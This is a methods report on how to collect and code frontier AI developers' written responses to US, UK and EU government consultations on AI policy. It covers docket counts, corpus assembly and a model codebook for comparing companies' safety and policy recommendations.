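# Comparing What Frontier AI Developers Tell Governments in Consultations

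## Company filings to government consultations, and how they are studied

Governments often ask for written views before they make policy on artificial intelligence (AI). A formal request of this kind is a consultation, whatever the government calls it, and usually anyone may respond. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly respond. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A filing is a company's written response, and a docket is the official file of one consultation, including its questions and responses.

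Filings are a useful record of what these companies ask of governments because several companies answer the same questions by the same deadline, in writing and under their own names. Few published studies look at frontier developers specifically. Most cover whole dockets and sort the respondents into broad types. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 responses from 40 US federal dockets and sorts respondents into six types, with OpenAI in the same category as any other business. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares respondents to AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, again by broad type. Some comparisons between frontier developers therefore rest on a direct reading of the filings, which deserves less trust than a result that several people have reached independently by applying the same written rule.

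### How a consultation runs

A 2024 US inquiry shows how a consultation usually runs. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful AI models with open weights. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and releasing them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation. In February 2024 it published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), with nine numbered questions, most of them split into lettered parts. Respondents had 30 days. They could skip questions and raise matters NTIA had left out, and NTIA asked them to note the number of each question they answered. It warned them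 to leave out confidential material because it would post the responses online. NTIA (2024) received 332 responses and used them in a report to the President, which in July 2024 advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being.

Companies can skip questions and add subjects, which matters when comparing their filings. Unprompted content, which a company raises itself, is usually a better guide to its priorities than prompted content, which answers a question the government asked.

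Telling which topics a company chose to raise and which it was asked about requires reading the consultation's questions as closely as the answers. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked how to secure AI agents, meaning systems that plan and take actions with little supervision. The official notice, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), excluded views on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks but listed models that pursue misaligned objectives among the risks it covered. A company's silence on cyberattacks in that docket is therefore not evidence of indifference, and a company that discussed misaligned objectives was responding to the notice rather than raising the topic on its own.

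### Kinds of consultation

When a US agency proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. The US consultations most relevant to this report are requests for comment and requests for information, which differ little in practice. In both, the agency publishes questions but no draft rule, and it has more discretion over how it uses the answers. NTIA had to submit a report to the President, while NIST said only that responses "may inform" its evaluations and technical guidelines.

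A company's filing is good evidence of what it asked for but poor evidence of what it got, because influence is hard to trace even where the law requires an agency to consider public comments. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

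In the European Union, consultations are run by the European Commission, which drafts EU law. For a call for evidence, the Commission publishes a short paper describing a problem and the options for dealing with it, and respondents submit free text through its website, usually within four weeks. The Commission also sends targeted questionnaires to people with a stake or expertise in the subject. These contain set questions, many of them multiple choice. It used one in spring 2025 to prepare guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Multiple-choice answers are easy to count but leave a company little room to raise other subjects.

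In the United Kingdom, companies can respond to a government consultation or submit written evidence to Parliament. A department running a policy consultation normally publishes its proposals with questions, and later publishes a response saying what it will do. Written evidence to Parliament goes to a committee of MPs or peers that scrutinises the government. The committee opens an inquiry, calls for evidence, questions witnesses and writes a report. Ministers reply to the report but need not accept it, so a company that submits evidence is trying to persuade legislators who can recommend a policy but not adopt it. A House of Lords committee held an inquiry of this kind into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, by the trade association techUK, records that the committee took written evidence between July and September 2023.

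### Who writes a filing, and who reads it

Filings generally come from a company's public policy or global affairs staff. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, addressed the company's filing of 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and marked it as approved for public release. Technical staff may also contribute. Anthropic (2026) drew on its own security research and on data about how people use its agents in its filing to CAISI. Industry bodies file too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) went into the same docket as the filings of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four companies that founded the Forum in 2023. Counting documents can therefore include the same company's views twice, once in its own filing and once in the Forum's.

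The intended readers are the officials who must write the report, rule or guideline. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents valued data and technical recommendations in filings. But companies know that competitors, journalists and campaigners can read a public docket too, so a filing is both advice to an agency and a public statement.

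Private lobbying leaves a much smaller public record than consultation filings. Federal disclosures show how much a company spends on lobbying, but not what its lobbyists said. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports spending of $7.1 million for Meta, $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. In October 2026 Anthropic confidentially gave a draft federal AI bill to a small number of congressional offices, and the public learned of it because Politico obtained a copy. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft would preempt, or override, some state laws on the same subject, including California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic publicly opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the proposal Anthropic has published. Without the leak, nobody outside those offices could have asked whether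 the draft met that condition.

Testimony is public, but the questioner directs it. The UK Parliament's transcript of a session on AI and copyright shows the chair asking Google's Roxanne Carter whether rights holders should be paid when AI systems use their works. She began by talking about Google's long partnership with the creative industries and the need for an "enabling copyright framework". A committee can press a witness who answers like that. Officials reading a filing usually cannot press the company, which may skip an awkward question without comment. A company has even more freedom in a blog post, because it chooses the subject, audience and timing.

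### Content analysis

Researchers use content analysis to turn text into data. They write rules for labelling passages, apply them to every document in a set, and count the results. Each label is called a code, and the labels and rules together make up the codebook. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), for example, includes a rule that scores a text's concern about AI safety from 0 (no mention) to 4 (strong demands). Under this rule, a filing that remarks in passing that "we need safe AI" scores 1 or 2, while one that calls for mandatory safety testing scores 4.

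A moderate discussion of safety with examples scores 3 on this scale, so a blunt one-sentence demand outranks several pages of careful discussion. The scale mixes salience, which is how much space a filing gives to a topic, with stance, which is what the filing asks for on that topic (support, opposition, or support with conditions). These are better kept apart when the texts come from companies with interests at stake. A company can write at length about testing in order to argue against a legal duty to test, and a measure of salience alone would make it look like an advocate. *When Models Disagree* (2026) avoids part of the problem because its coding rules record support or opposition separately from a comment's main argument.

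Companies and governments may use "safety", "security" or "risk management" for much the same concern, and the preferred terms change over time. The term "safety content" therefore covers passages on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, whatever word the company uses, including passages on testing, misuse, loss of control and the theft of models. For example, Anthropic's CAISI filing discussed agents that work as designed, stay within their permissions and still pursue the wrong goal. It did so under the heading of security because the agency had asked about security.

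Once filings are coded, they can be compared in four ways. The simplest is to compare firms in one docket, where all of them face the same questions and deadline. Even there, companies answer different questions. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), an index of the CAISI docket from the Technology Policy Institute, lists Amazon under all five groups of questions and Google mainly under two. If Google wrote less about monitoring, for example, that may be because of the questions it chose to answer, not its views on monitoring.

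A comparison of one company's filings over time has to account for changes in the government's questions. In 2024, NTIA asked about both the risks and the benefits of open weights. In 2025, the Trump administration requested ideas for its AI Action Plan, a statement of its AI priorities. According to NITRD, the federal research coordination office that posted the responses, the government wanted ideas that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements off private companies. Later that year, the White House asked the public to identify existing federal rules that hinder AI, in OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a company wrote less about danger in 2025 than in 2024, its views may have changed, or it may have been answering a different question.

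Comparisons between jurisdictions examine what a company tells Washington and what it tells Brussels or London. They have the same weakness to a greater degree, because the filings differ in document type as well as in the questions they answer. *Lost in Translation* also found that the set of respondents varied significantly across the three countries, which it attributes partly to each government's outreach and the design of each consultation. A company's rank within one country's docket therefore does not carry over to another's.

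The last comparison is between a company's filings and what it and its executives say in public. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) maps the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from policy papers and executives' essays. Its main source for Microsoft is a 2023 paper, while its comparison with Anthropic relies on an essay from September 2026, so some of the contrast between the two companies may come from the three-year gap. Filings in a single docket avoid this problem because they date from about the same time, which is a good reason to begin with filings and add public statements afterwards.

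### The main consultations, 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main AI consultations in which frontier developers filed. The last column gives examples of those companies, not a full roll.

| Open for responses | Government body and subject | Kind | Filers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April to 12 June 2023 | NTIA: AI accountability | US request for comment | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
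| July to September 2023 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee: large language models | UK parliamentary call for evidence | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 26 February to 27 March 2024 | NTIA: open model weights | US request for comment | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 | UK government: copyright and AI | UK policy consultation | Google, OpenAI |
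| 6 February to 15 March 2025 | OSTP: AI Action Plan | US request for information | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| 26 September to 27 October 2025 | OSTP: regulatory reform on AI | US request for information | OpenAI |
| 8 January to 9 March 2026 | NIST (CAISI): security of AI agents | US request for information | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Press attention to these consultations has been uneven. The AI Action Plan request drew more than 10,000 responses, and outlets such as PYMNTS, in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, and Just Security reported what the best-known companies had asked for. The 2026 CAISI request is more technical and easier to overlook, though five large developers answered it. The index by Wallsten and Oh Lam is the easiest place to start with that docket, but it is no substitute for the documents because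 its list for Anthropic omits question 1(d), on how threats are changing, which Anthropic answered under a separate heading.

Other consultations are only leads for now, because the available records show that a government asked for input, but not that a frontier developer replied. One is OSTP's 2023 request on national AI priorities, whose docket number appears in a later filing by the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research centre. Another is the US health department's request on the adoption of AI, which closed on 23 February 2026 and appears in *RFIs & public comments*, an unofficial list drawn from the US government's daily gazette. A third is the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce, which opened on 10 March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2026) and heard its final panel, of ministers, in July (Business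 and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

The request for information on a national plan for AI research was open from 29 April to 29 May 2025. On its results page, *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, the NITRD office said it would also consider responses already submitted for the AI Action Plan. A developer that had filed on the Action Plan in March could therefore have its views considered for the research plan without filing again, so its absence from the second docket does not show whether it was interested in the subject.

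## Collecting the filings

Before coding anything, a researcher has to assemble a corpus, the set of documents the study will cover. For frontier developers the corpus is small, because five companies and seven consultations give at most 35 filings. But some of the documents are hard to find, and most steps in collecting them involve a choice that can change the results.

### Choosing companies and consultations

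Researchers should list the companies before collecting any filings, using a rule such as "trains general-purpose models at the frontier". A list compiled from a docket contains only the companies that filed, so researchers would miss those that did not.

A company may file under several names. Google appears in US dockets as Google LLC, Google Inc. and its subsidiary DeepMind, and Tran and colleagues had to match such variants before they could count organisations. Microsoft's filings are harder to count. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a nonprofit's partial list of responses to the 2024 consultation, has separate entries for Microsoft and its code-hosting subsidiary, GitHub. Counting both as Microsoft's would give it two filings and its rivals one each, and GitHub has business interests of its own. It is better to record GitHub separately,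 note its parent, and compare only Microsoft's own filing with those of the other developers.

To find consultations, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily gazette, for eight terms such as "Frontier Model" and "Open Model Weights". They got 208 results and kept the 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Requiring a response makes sense for their subject, the evidence that reaches regulators. In a study of companies, it would exclude useful filings, because a filing shows what a company asked for even if the agency never responded. Starting from the filings that companies have publicised is even worse, because it leaves out those they preferred not to publicise.

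### Finding and logging the right copy

Where a government has published a filing, the official copy should be the main text. Companies often post their own copies too, and these can differ. A company writes its own introduction to the web version and can edit or remove the page at any time. The introduction to OpenAI's (2024) open-weights filing on its website, for example, contains a harmless error. It describes the filing as a response to NTIA's "March 2024 Request for Information", but NTIA issued a request for comment in February.

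Company copies are available sooner than official ones. The AI Action Plan request closed on 15 March 2025, and NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025) dates the official release to 24 April. Until then, analysts had only what respondents chose to publish. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared four developers in Fortune two days after the deadline. Microsoft had not yet released its full filing, so Meyer relied on a blog post by the company's president, Brad Smith, about export controls on AI chips. An analyst who coded Microsoft's priorities from that article would have recorded only export controls.

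Official copies may also be incomplete. NITRD said it had worked to remove proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material from the Action Plan responses before posting them. A researcher who has both the official copy and the company's own should keep and compare both, since the government may have redacted a passage that appears only in the company's version.

Each filing then needs a log entry with the company, docket number, date on the document, length, source of the copy and download date. The docket number can be ambiguous. The 2024 open-weights consultation has two, NTIA-2023-0009 on Regulations.gov, the federal website for public comments, and 240216-0052 at the Commerce Department. *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024), from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), gives the first number, while the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT,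 2024) gives the second. A search for only one could miss filings.

Dates in docket numbers, file names and later accounts are also unreliable. The first docket number contains "2023", but the consultation opened in February 2024. CDT's file name ends in 03272023, but its letter is dated 27 March 2024. The White House (2025) said that responses to the Action Plan request came in "over a seven-week span", but the request appeared on 6 February, 37 days before the deadline. The notice is the best source for the opening and closing dates, and the letter is the best source for the filing date.

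Length should be measured in words, after some cleaning. Tran and colleagues removed restated questions, footnotes, reference lists and signature blocks before counting. Otherwise, a company that copies out every question looks more thorough than one that only answers them. Meta (2024), the company's filing on open weights, lists sections up to page 47 in its table of contents, but it uses NTIA's questions as section headings, at least one of them word for word.

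Attachments need their own rule. Tran and colleagues kept only the first file in each response. They checked all 165 responses with several files and found that the additional files were mostly duplicates or supporting material, such as research papers and news articles. A developer's supporting material, however, could be its own safety policy. Leaving the policy out would lose something the company chose to show officials, but adding it to the main text would make the company seem to write far more about safety than a rival that only linked to its policy. Storing attachments separately and reporting results with and without them avoids both problems.

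They also dropped every response shorter than two pages, because most of these came from individuals and had little substance. That rule does not suit a corpus of company filings, where a one-page letter endorsing a trade association's position is well worth keeping.

### Why published counts disagree

Sources give different totals for the same docket. For the open-weights consultation, NTIA reported 332 responses on 5 April 2024, nine days after the deadline. The Open Source Initiative reported 362 without explaining the figure, which might include later postings or be a typing error. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) counted 326 after removing duplicates.

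The Action Plan figures differ by more. *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Mintz, reported that count in March 2025, before the government had published any responses. In April NITRD posted 10,068 responses and said it had removed duplicates and those that did not address the request. Since those removals would have lowered the total, the March figure was probably an early or partial count, though neither source explains the gap.

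Agencies cause part of the confusion. Aaronson quotes a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that some agencies did not clearly explain how they posted comments, so users could draw wrong conclusions about who had commented and how many people had.

These discrepancies hardly affect a comparison of five named companies, but they matter when someone reports a share. Aaronson identified 30 firms among the open-weights respondents, which is 9.2% of 326 or 8.3% of 362, a trivial difference. A stricter filter can change the share much more. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 responses and kept 2,664, of which businesses had sent 709. Those 709 are 27% of the final corpus and 5% of the original one. Readers need the counting rule to interpret either percentage. A usable rule includes the source and date of the count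 and the treatment of duplicates, attachments and short responses.

Duplicates also need different handling in a study of companies. Tran and colleagues removed any response that was at least 90% similar to another in the same docket, which is a good way to handle mass campaigns. But if a developer's filing closely matched its trade association's, the overlap would be a finding about coordination, so both filings should stay in the corpus with a flag.

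### What governments publish and withhold

US agencies usually publish responses in full, and NTIA said in 2024 that it would generally post them without change. In the Action Plan consultation, CDT (2025) said its response was approved for public release and contained no confidential information. It also allowed the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". This permission makes influence harder to trace, since officials could adopt a company's wording without citing the source.

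Agencies still do not automatically publish every response. Tran and colleagues found 146 responses in the dockets they studied that agencies had not made public, and requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Other researchers can request missing US filings the same way, although the Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information.

The European Commission posts responses to a call for evidence on its website. The person who submits an organisation's response can keep their name private, but the organisation's name normally appears. For targeted questionnaires, the Commission sometimes releases only a summary of the answers, which is no use for comparing companies. EU law gives the public a right to request documents from the Commission, with an exception for commercial interests.

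In the United Kingdom, parliamentary committees normally publish the written evidence they accept, though they can withhold or redact it, and give each item a reference number. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's evidence to the 2023 Lords inquiry on large language models as LLM0114. Government departments more often publish a summary of the responses than the responses themselves, sometimes with a list of the organisations that replied. For a consultation such as the one on copyright and AI, a researcher may therefore depend on copies that the companies post themselves, or on a freedom of information request.

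A corpus covering all three jurisdictions will therefore be most complete for US consultations and UK parliamentary inquiries. It will be least complete for UK departmental consultations and EU questionnaires, where companies have the most control over which of their filings are public.

### Joint letters and trade associations

Some organisations appear in a docket more than once. The Open Source Initiative, for example, sent its own letter and also signed a joint one on open weights drafted by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla. A joint letter belongs in the corpus once, with its signatories listed. Signing is evidence that an organisation accepted the text, but the wording is usually a compromise, so a signatory's own letter is better evidence of its priorities.

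Trade associations are a bigger problem, because a company can let an association argue for something it would rather not request under its own name. An association's filing also may not reflect every member's view. SIIA has roughly 375 member companies, and nobody should assume that they all agree on open weights. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, says its safety working group includes both organisations that release their weights and organisations that do not. Its filing defended the release of open weights while holding that the market has room for both approaches. A developer that keeps its weights closed might accept that position without ever having argued for it.

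Large companies may have more say than other members in what an industry association files. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested this, and a third, from a technical research organisation, called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" on governments. An association's filing could therefore reflect the views of a few large members while appearing to speak for hundreds. That is a good reason to collect these filings, but it does not show which member wrote which sentence. The filings should have their own rows, with links to the developers that belong to each association. An association's position should be coded as a company's own only if the company has explicitly endorsed it.

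### Recording silence

A grid of companies against consultations shows which filings are missing. The sample below covers five developers. "Filed" means there is evidence of a filing, even if its text is not yet public. "Unknown" means no evidence has turned up either way.

| Consultation | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA: AI accountability, 2023 | Filed | Filed | Unknown | Filed | Filed |
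| House of Lords: large language models, 2023 | Unknown | Filed | Filed | Filed | Filed |
| NTIA: open model weights, 2024 | Unknown | Filed | Filed | Filed | Filed |
| UK government: copyright and AI, 2024–25 | Unknown | Filed | Unknown | Unknown | Filed |
| OSTP: AI Action Plan, as known on 17 March 2025 | Filed | Filed | Unknown | Filed, no text | Filed |
| OSTP: AI Action Plan, after the official release | Filed | Filed | Filed | Filed | Filed |
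| OSTP: regulatory reform, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Filed |
| NIST (CAISI): security of AI agents, 2026 | Filed | Filed | Unknown | Filed | Filed |

The third possible entry, "did not file", does not appear in the sample. Using it requires a search of the complete official list under every name the company uses, because secondary lists can be incomplete. For example, the Open Source Initiative's list of responses on open weights omits OpenAI, which certainly filed, so Anthropic's absence from that list does not prove that it didn't file. Even a full search of the official list can miss a response that the agency withheld.

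The two rows for the Action Plan show why each entry needs a date. On 17 March 2025 Meyer wrote that Meta had "presumably" filed but had not publicised its proposals, so the correct entry then was "unknown". Coding Meta as having no view would have been a mistake, because it had filed, as the official release later showed. It also had a stake in the outcome, since the request mentioned open-source development and Meta was then releasing the weights of its main models.

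A company that really did not file may still have strong views. It may have relied on an association to file, met officials in private or run out of time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a large business lobby, complained about the short comment period in the open-weights consultation. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for a frontier developer with policy staff, but a small team may still have to choose between concurrent consultations.

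A developer that did not file should count as missing data. If four of the five developers filed and three of them supported preemption, the result should be reported as three out of four filers. Support among all five could be 60% or 80%, depending on the position of the one that did not file. Coding that company as "no position" would wrongly narrow this range to 60%.

### Private lobbying

A more basic objection is that companies do much of their persuading in private. Wei and colleagues used interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. In 15 of the interviews, experts described agenda-setting (steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others) as an important channel of influence. In 13, they named advocacy, such as dinners, private meetings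 and informational events. Consultation filings came up mainly in one interview, where the expert mentioned the many industry comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Wei and colleagues treat this as a possible, limited case of overloading an agency with information.

They also write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private". If that is right, filings are biased as well as incomplete. But they support this with two press reports, not their interviews, and they did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Their sample was not random, and they looked only for harmful influence. The claim is plausible, but we can't tell from it how large the gap is or which companies have one.

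The direction of the bias may also change. In early 2024 the US government was open to some regulation of AI, so a company had reason to sound cooperative. A year later the Trump administration wanted less regulation, and the same company had reason to sound more hostile to it than it was. A request is therefore better evidence of a company's real position when it goes against what the government wants to hear. For example, a call for mandatory testing was stronger evidence in March 2025 than it would have been in 2023.

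Other records fill part of the gap. Wei and colleagues cite one count that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023, and another that AI companies and their allies accounted for 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year. Like spending disclosures, these figures don't show what anyone said. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, draws on news coverage. It identifies 27 patterns by which companies bend regulation to their own interests, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can reveal conduct that never reaches a docket, but only if a journalist has reported it.

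A collection of filings shows what each company was willing to request under its own name on a given date, and how that differed from what its competitors requested in answer to the same questions. Outsiders can also compare these public positions with any private lobbying that leaks, as Anthropic's draft bill did. The filings don't show how hard a company pushed for a request or whether it privately asked for the opposite.

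## Designing a coding scheme

After collecting the filings, a researcher must decide what unit of text to label, whether to measure how much attention a company gives a topic or what position it takes, how much to infer beyond the literal wording, and whether to write the codes before or after reading the filings. These choices are best made before the researcher knows which company the results will favor.

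### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the piece of text that receives a code. Coding whole documents is quickest, but a company can support a rule on one page and oppose it on the next, and one label per document hides that. Paragraphs are easy to identify and keep a company's reasons next to its requests, but their length varies widely, and one may contain several requests or none.

Political scientists have faced the same choice with election manifestos. Coders in the Manifesto Project, a long-running study of party programmes, split a sentence when it makes more than one point. Däubler and colleagues (2012), in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, argued that ordinary sentences work as units, but according to *Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025), splitting remains prevalent. Splitting sentences follows the meaning more closely, but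 coders may split them in different places, and standard software cannot find the boundaries. At the extremes, according to the lecture slides *Day 3*, a computer that cuts a text into pairs of adjacent words produces the same units every time, while trained people who pick out each statement get closer to what the writer meant.

For company filings, the most useful unit to code is usually the recommendation, a request for one specific action, because officials can accept or reject each one. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, used this unit in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). The institute used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations' AI Action Plan responses, or about 6.6 each, and recorded which office or agency each recommendation concerned.

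Coding by recommendation leaves out warnings and arguments that don't lead to a request. Coders also need a rule for what counts as a recommendation, because some proposals are hedged. In its 2024 filing on open weights, for example, OpenAI wrote that protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks "might involve" giving infrastructure operators early access to models. A workable rule is to count a passage as a recommendation if an official could later check whether someone had taken the proposed action, and to flag hedged recommendations. A study of both salience and stance needs to code paragraphs for salience and recommendations for stance.

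### Salience and stance

*Measuring issue importance for political parties using LLMs*, whose authors include Kenneth Benoit and Mik Laver, treats a party's position on an issue and how much the party cares about it as separate measurements. Early manifesto research concentrated on how much parties cared. Consultation filings should be coded for both. IFP found 194 recommendations on export controls. Most were to strengthen the controls or make them work better, but many were to streamline them and reduce the cost to American companies. A count of recommendations on the topic doesn't separate the two groups.

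*Sentiment is Not Stance* (Bestvater and Monroe, 2023) points out that a stance is always towards a particular target, while sentiment scores measure the overall tone of a text. A filing's tone therefore does not reveal its stance, and the codebook should state the target in full. If the target for preemption is "federal law should override state AI laws", then "support" means the same thing in every filing.

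Some automated scores measure neither salience nor stance. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores AI policies on five subjects, including safety and national security. The software cuts each document into overlapping 200-word chunks, compares every chunk with 31 written definitions, and keeps the best match for each definition. A single closely matching passage can therefore give a long document a high score. Carvão and colleagues also state that the scores do not show whether a provision promotes or restricts something. A tool like this can help a researcher find passages worth reading, but it cannot compare companies' positions.

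A simpler measure of salience is the share of a filing's words that are in paragraphs on the topic. Analysts should also report the number of words in those paragraphs, because the share can fall even when a company writes more about the topic, as when it doubles its text on safety but triples the length of its filing.

### Explicit wording and inferred meaning

*Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis* (Hsieh and Shannon, 2005) distinguishes manifest content, the words on the page, from latent content, the meaning a reader finds in them. In its hypothetical study of conversations about hospice care, the researcher counts "die", "dying" and "death", then looks for the euphemisms people used instead. The same method can find safety content that a company describes in other terms.

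Word counts are easy to produce and repeat, but they miss a lot. Three paragraphs of OpenAI's 2024 filing discuss testing models for catastrophic risk without using the word "safety". A count of that word would also include every mention of the US AI Safety Institute, even in a request to close it.

Coders therefore have to infer some meaning, but they should not infer motives. They can treat "catastrophic risks" as safety content, but they should not decide that a company wants mandatory testing because it would hurt smaller rivals, since the filing cannot confirm this. Coders' opinions of the author can also influence their codes. *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017) reports an experiment in which ten coders each read 200 manifesto statements on immigration with randomly assigned party labels. They were more likely to code a statement as pro-immigration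 if it carried the Greens' name, though the names of mainstream parties had no effect. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reputations on safety, so the researcher should remove company names before coding. This will not always hide the author's identity, because companies often mention their own products.

### Codes fixed in advance or drawn from the text

A researcher can write the codes before reading the documents or develop them while reading. According to *The qualitative content analysis process*, codes written in advance suit comparisons over time, while drawing codes from the text is recommended where there is little earlier research. Hsieh and Shannon warn that people who start with a theory are more likely to find evidence that supports it. Drawing codes from the text reduces that risk and can reveal unexpected subjects, but the codes may not fit other documents.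 IFP used this approach to group the Action Plan recommendations into 20 topics. Those topics describe the 2025 docket well, but there is no reason to expect them to suit the 2024 inquiry into open weights.

A comparison of companies needs mostly fixed codes, with an "other" code for whatever does not fit. The researcher can test a draft on a few filings from different companies and years, read everything under "other", and add any codes that are clearly missing. The codebook should then stay fixed, and the researcher should recode the test filings with the final version. Hsieh and Shannon suggest highlighting every relevant passage before coding any of them. Doing this for safety content makes the researcher less likely to miss passages with unfamiliar vocabulary.

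### A model codebook

The first table lists codes for the subject of a recommendation. It separates risks from safety measures because one recommendation can involve both, as in a request to test whether models can help make biological weapons. Most of the 2025 examples come from filings quoted or summarised in Just Security and in *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025).

| Type | Code | Covers | Example |
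|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Severe misuse | People using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or major cyberattacks | Anthropic, 2025: new models could help people develop biological or cyber weapons |
| Risk | Loss of control | AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended, or resisting correction | Anthropic, 2026: agents that stay within their permissions but pursue the wrong goal |
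| Risk | Severe, kind not stated | "Catastrophic" or similar wording without details | OpenAI, 2024: "catastrophic risks" |
| Safety measure | Pre-release testing | Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release | Anthropic, 2025: require tests if there is evidence of critical national security risks |
| Safety measure | Release safeguards | Fixing or withholding a model that tests show to be dangerous | OpenAI, 2024: reduce high risks before release |
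| Safety measure | Security of model weights | Preventing theft or leaks of weights | Anthropic, 2025: government and industry should strengthen security at frontier laboratories |
| Safety measure | Incident reporting | Reporting serious failures, misuse or security breaches | Center for Data Innovation (a think tank), 2025: a national database of AI incidents |
| Safety measure | Government testing bodies | Creating, funding, changing or closing a public body that tests models | Anthropic, 2025: keep the US AI Safety Institute |
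| Other topic | Competition with China | Export controls and other measures meant to keep the US ahead | Google, 2025: avoid export rules that burden US cloud companies disproportionately |
| Other topic | Preemption | Federal law overriding state AI laws | Google, 2025: preempt state laws affecting frontier models |
| Other topic | Infrastructure | Data centres, energy and permits | Anthropic, 2025: 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 |
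| Other topic | Copyright | Use of protected works to train models | OpenAI, 2025: preserve fair use for AI training |
| Other topic | Openness | Rules or support for releasing model weights | Meta, 2025: no export controls on open weights |
| Other topic | Other | Anything else | Microsoft, 2025: US defence agencies should use domestic models |

"Release safeguards" has its own code because a company could agree to test its models without agreeing to act on the results. The second table lists what coders record about each recommendation.

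| Field | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Level requested (safety measures) | Binding duty; voluntary practice; nothing; unclear | "Nothing" means the company asks that no duty or practice apply |
| Stance (other topics) | Support; oppose; support with conditions | Judge it against the target written in the codebook |
| On whom it falls | All developers; developers above a threshold; businesses using the model; government; other; unclear | Write down any threshold |
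| China as a reason | Yes; no | Choose "yes" when the company uses competition with China to justify the request, whatever its topic |
| Prompt | Asked; listed; unprompted | Check the government's notice, not the company's headings |
| Evidence | Exact words and page | Leave no code without a quotation |

Coders record a position when a company asks the government not to impose a requirement, such as when it writes that small developers should be exempt from testing. They make no entry for testing if the company never mentions it.

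The level of obligation a company requests can separate companies that otherwise look alike. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic saw a role for a government body that works with developers on national security. OpenAI proposed a "voluntary partnership", perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Anthropic wanted to keep the institute and wrote that, if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems". A codebook that recorded only support for a government body would treat these as the same position.

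China has both a topic code and a separate field because companies often mention it to support other requests. For example, according to Just Security, OpenAI supported its recommendation on copyright by calling fair use a matter of national security, arguing that Chinese competitors had unrestricted access to copyrighted data.

### Prompted and unprompted content

The "prompt" field records how a topic entered the filing. A topic is "asked" if the government asked a specific question about it, "listed" if the notice named it without a specific question, and "unprompted" if the company raised it on its own. General invitations cannot count as prompts, because then every possible topic would be prompted. For example, NTIA ended its 2024 request by asking what other issues it should consider.

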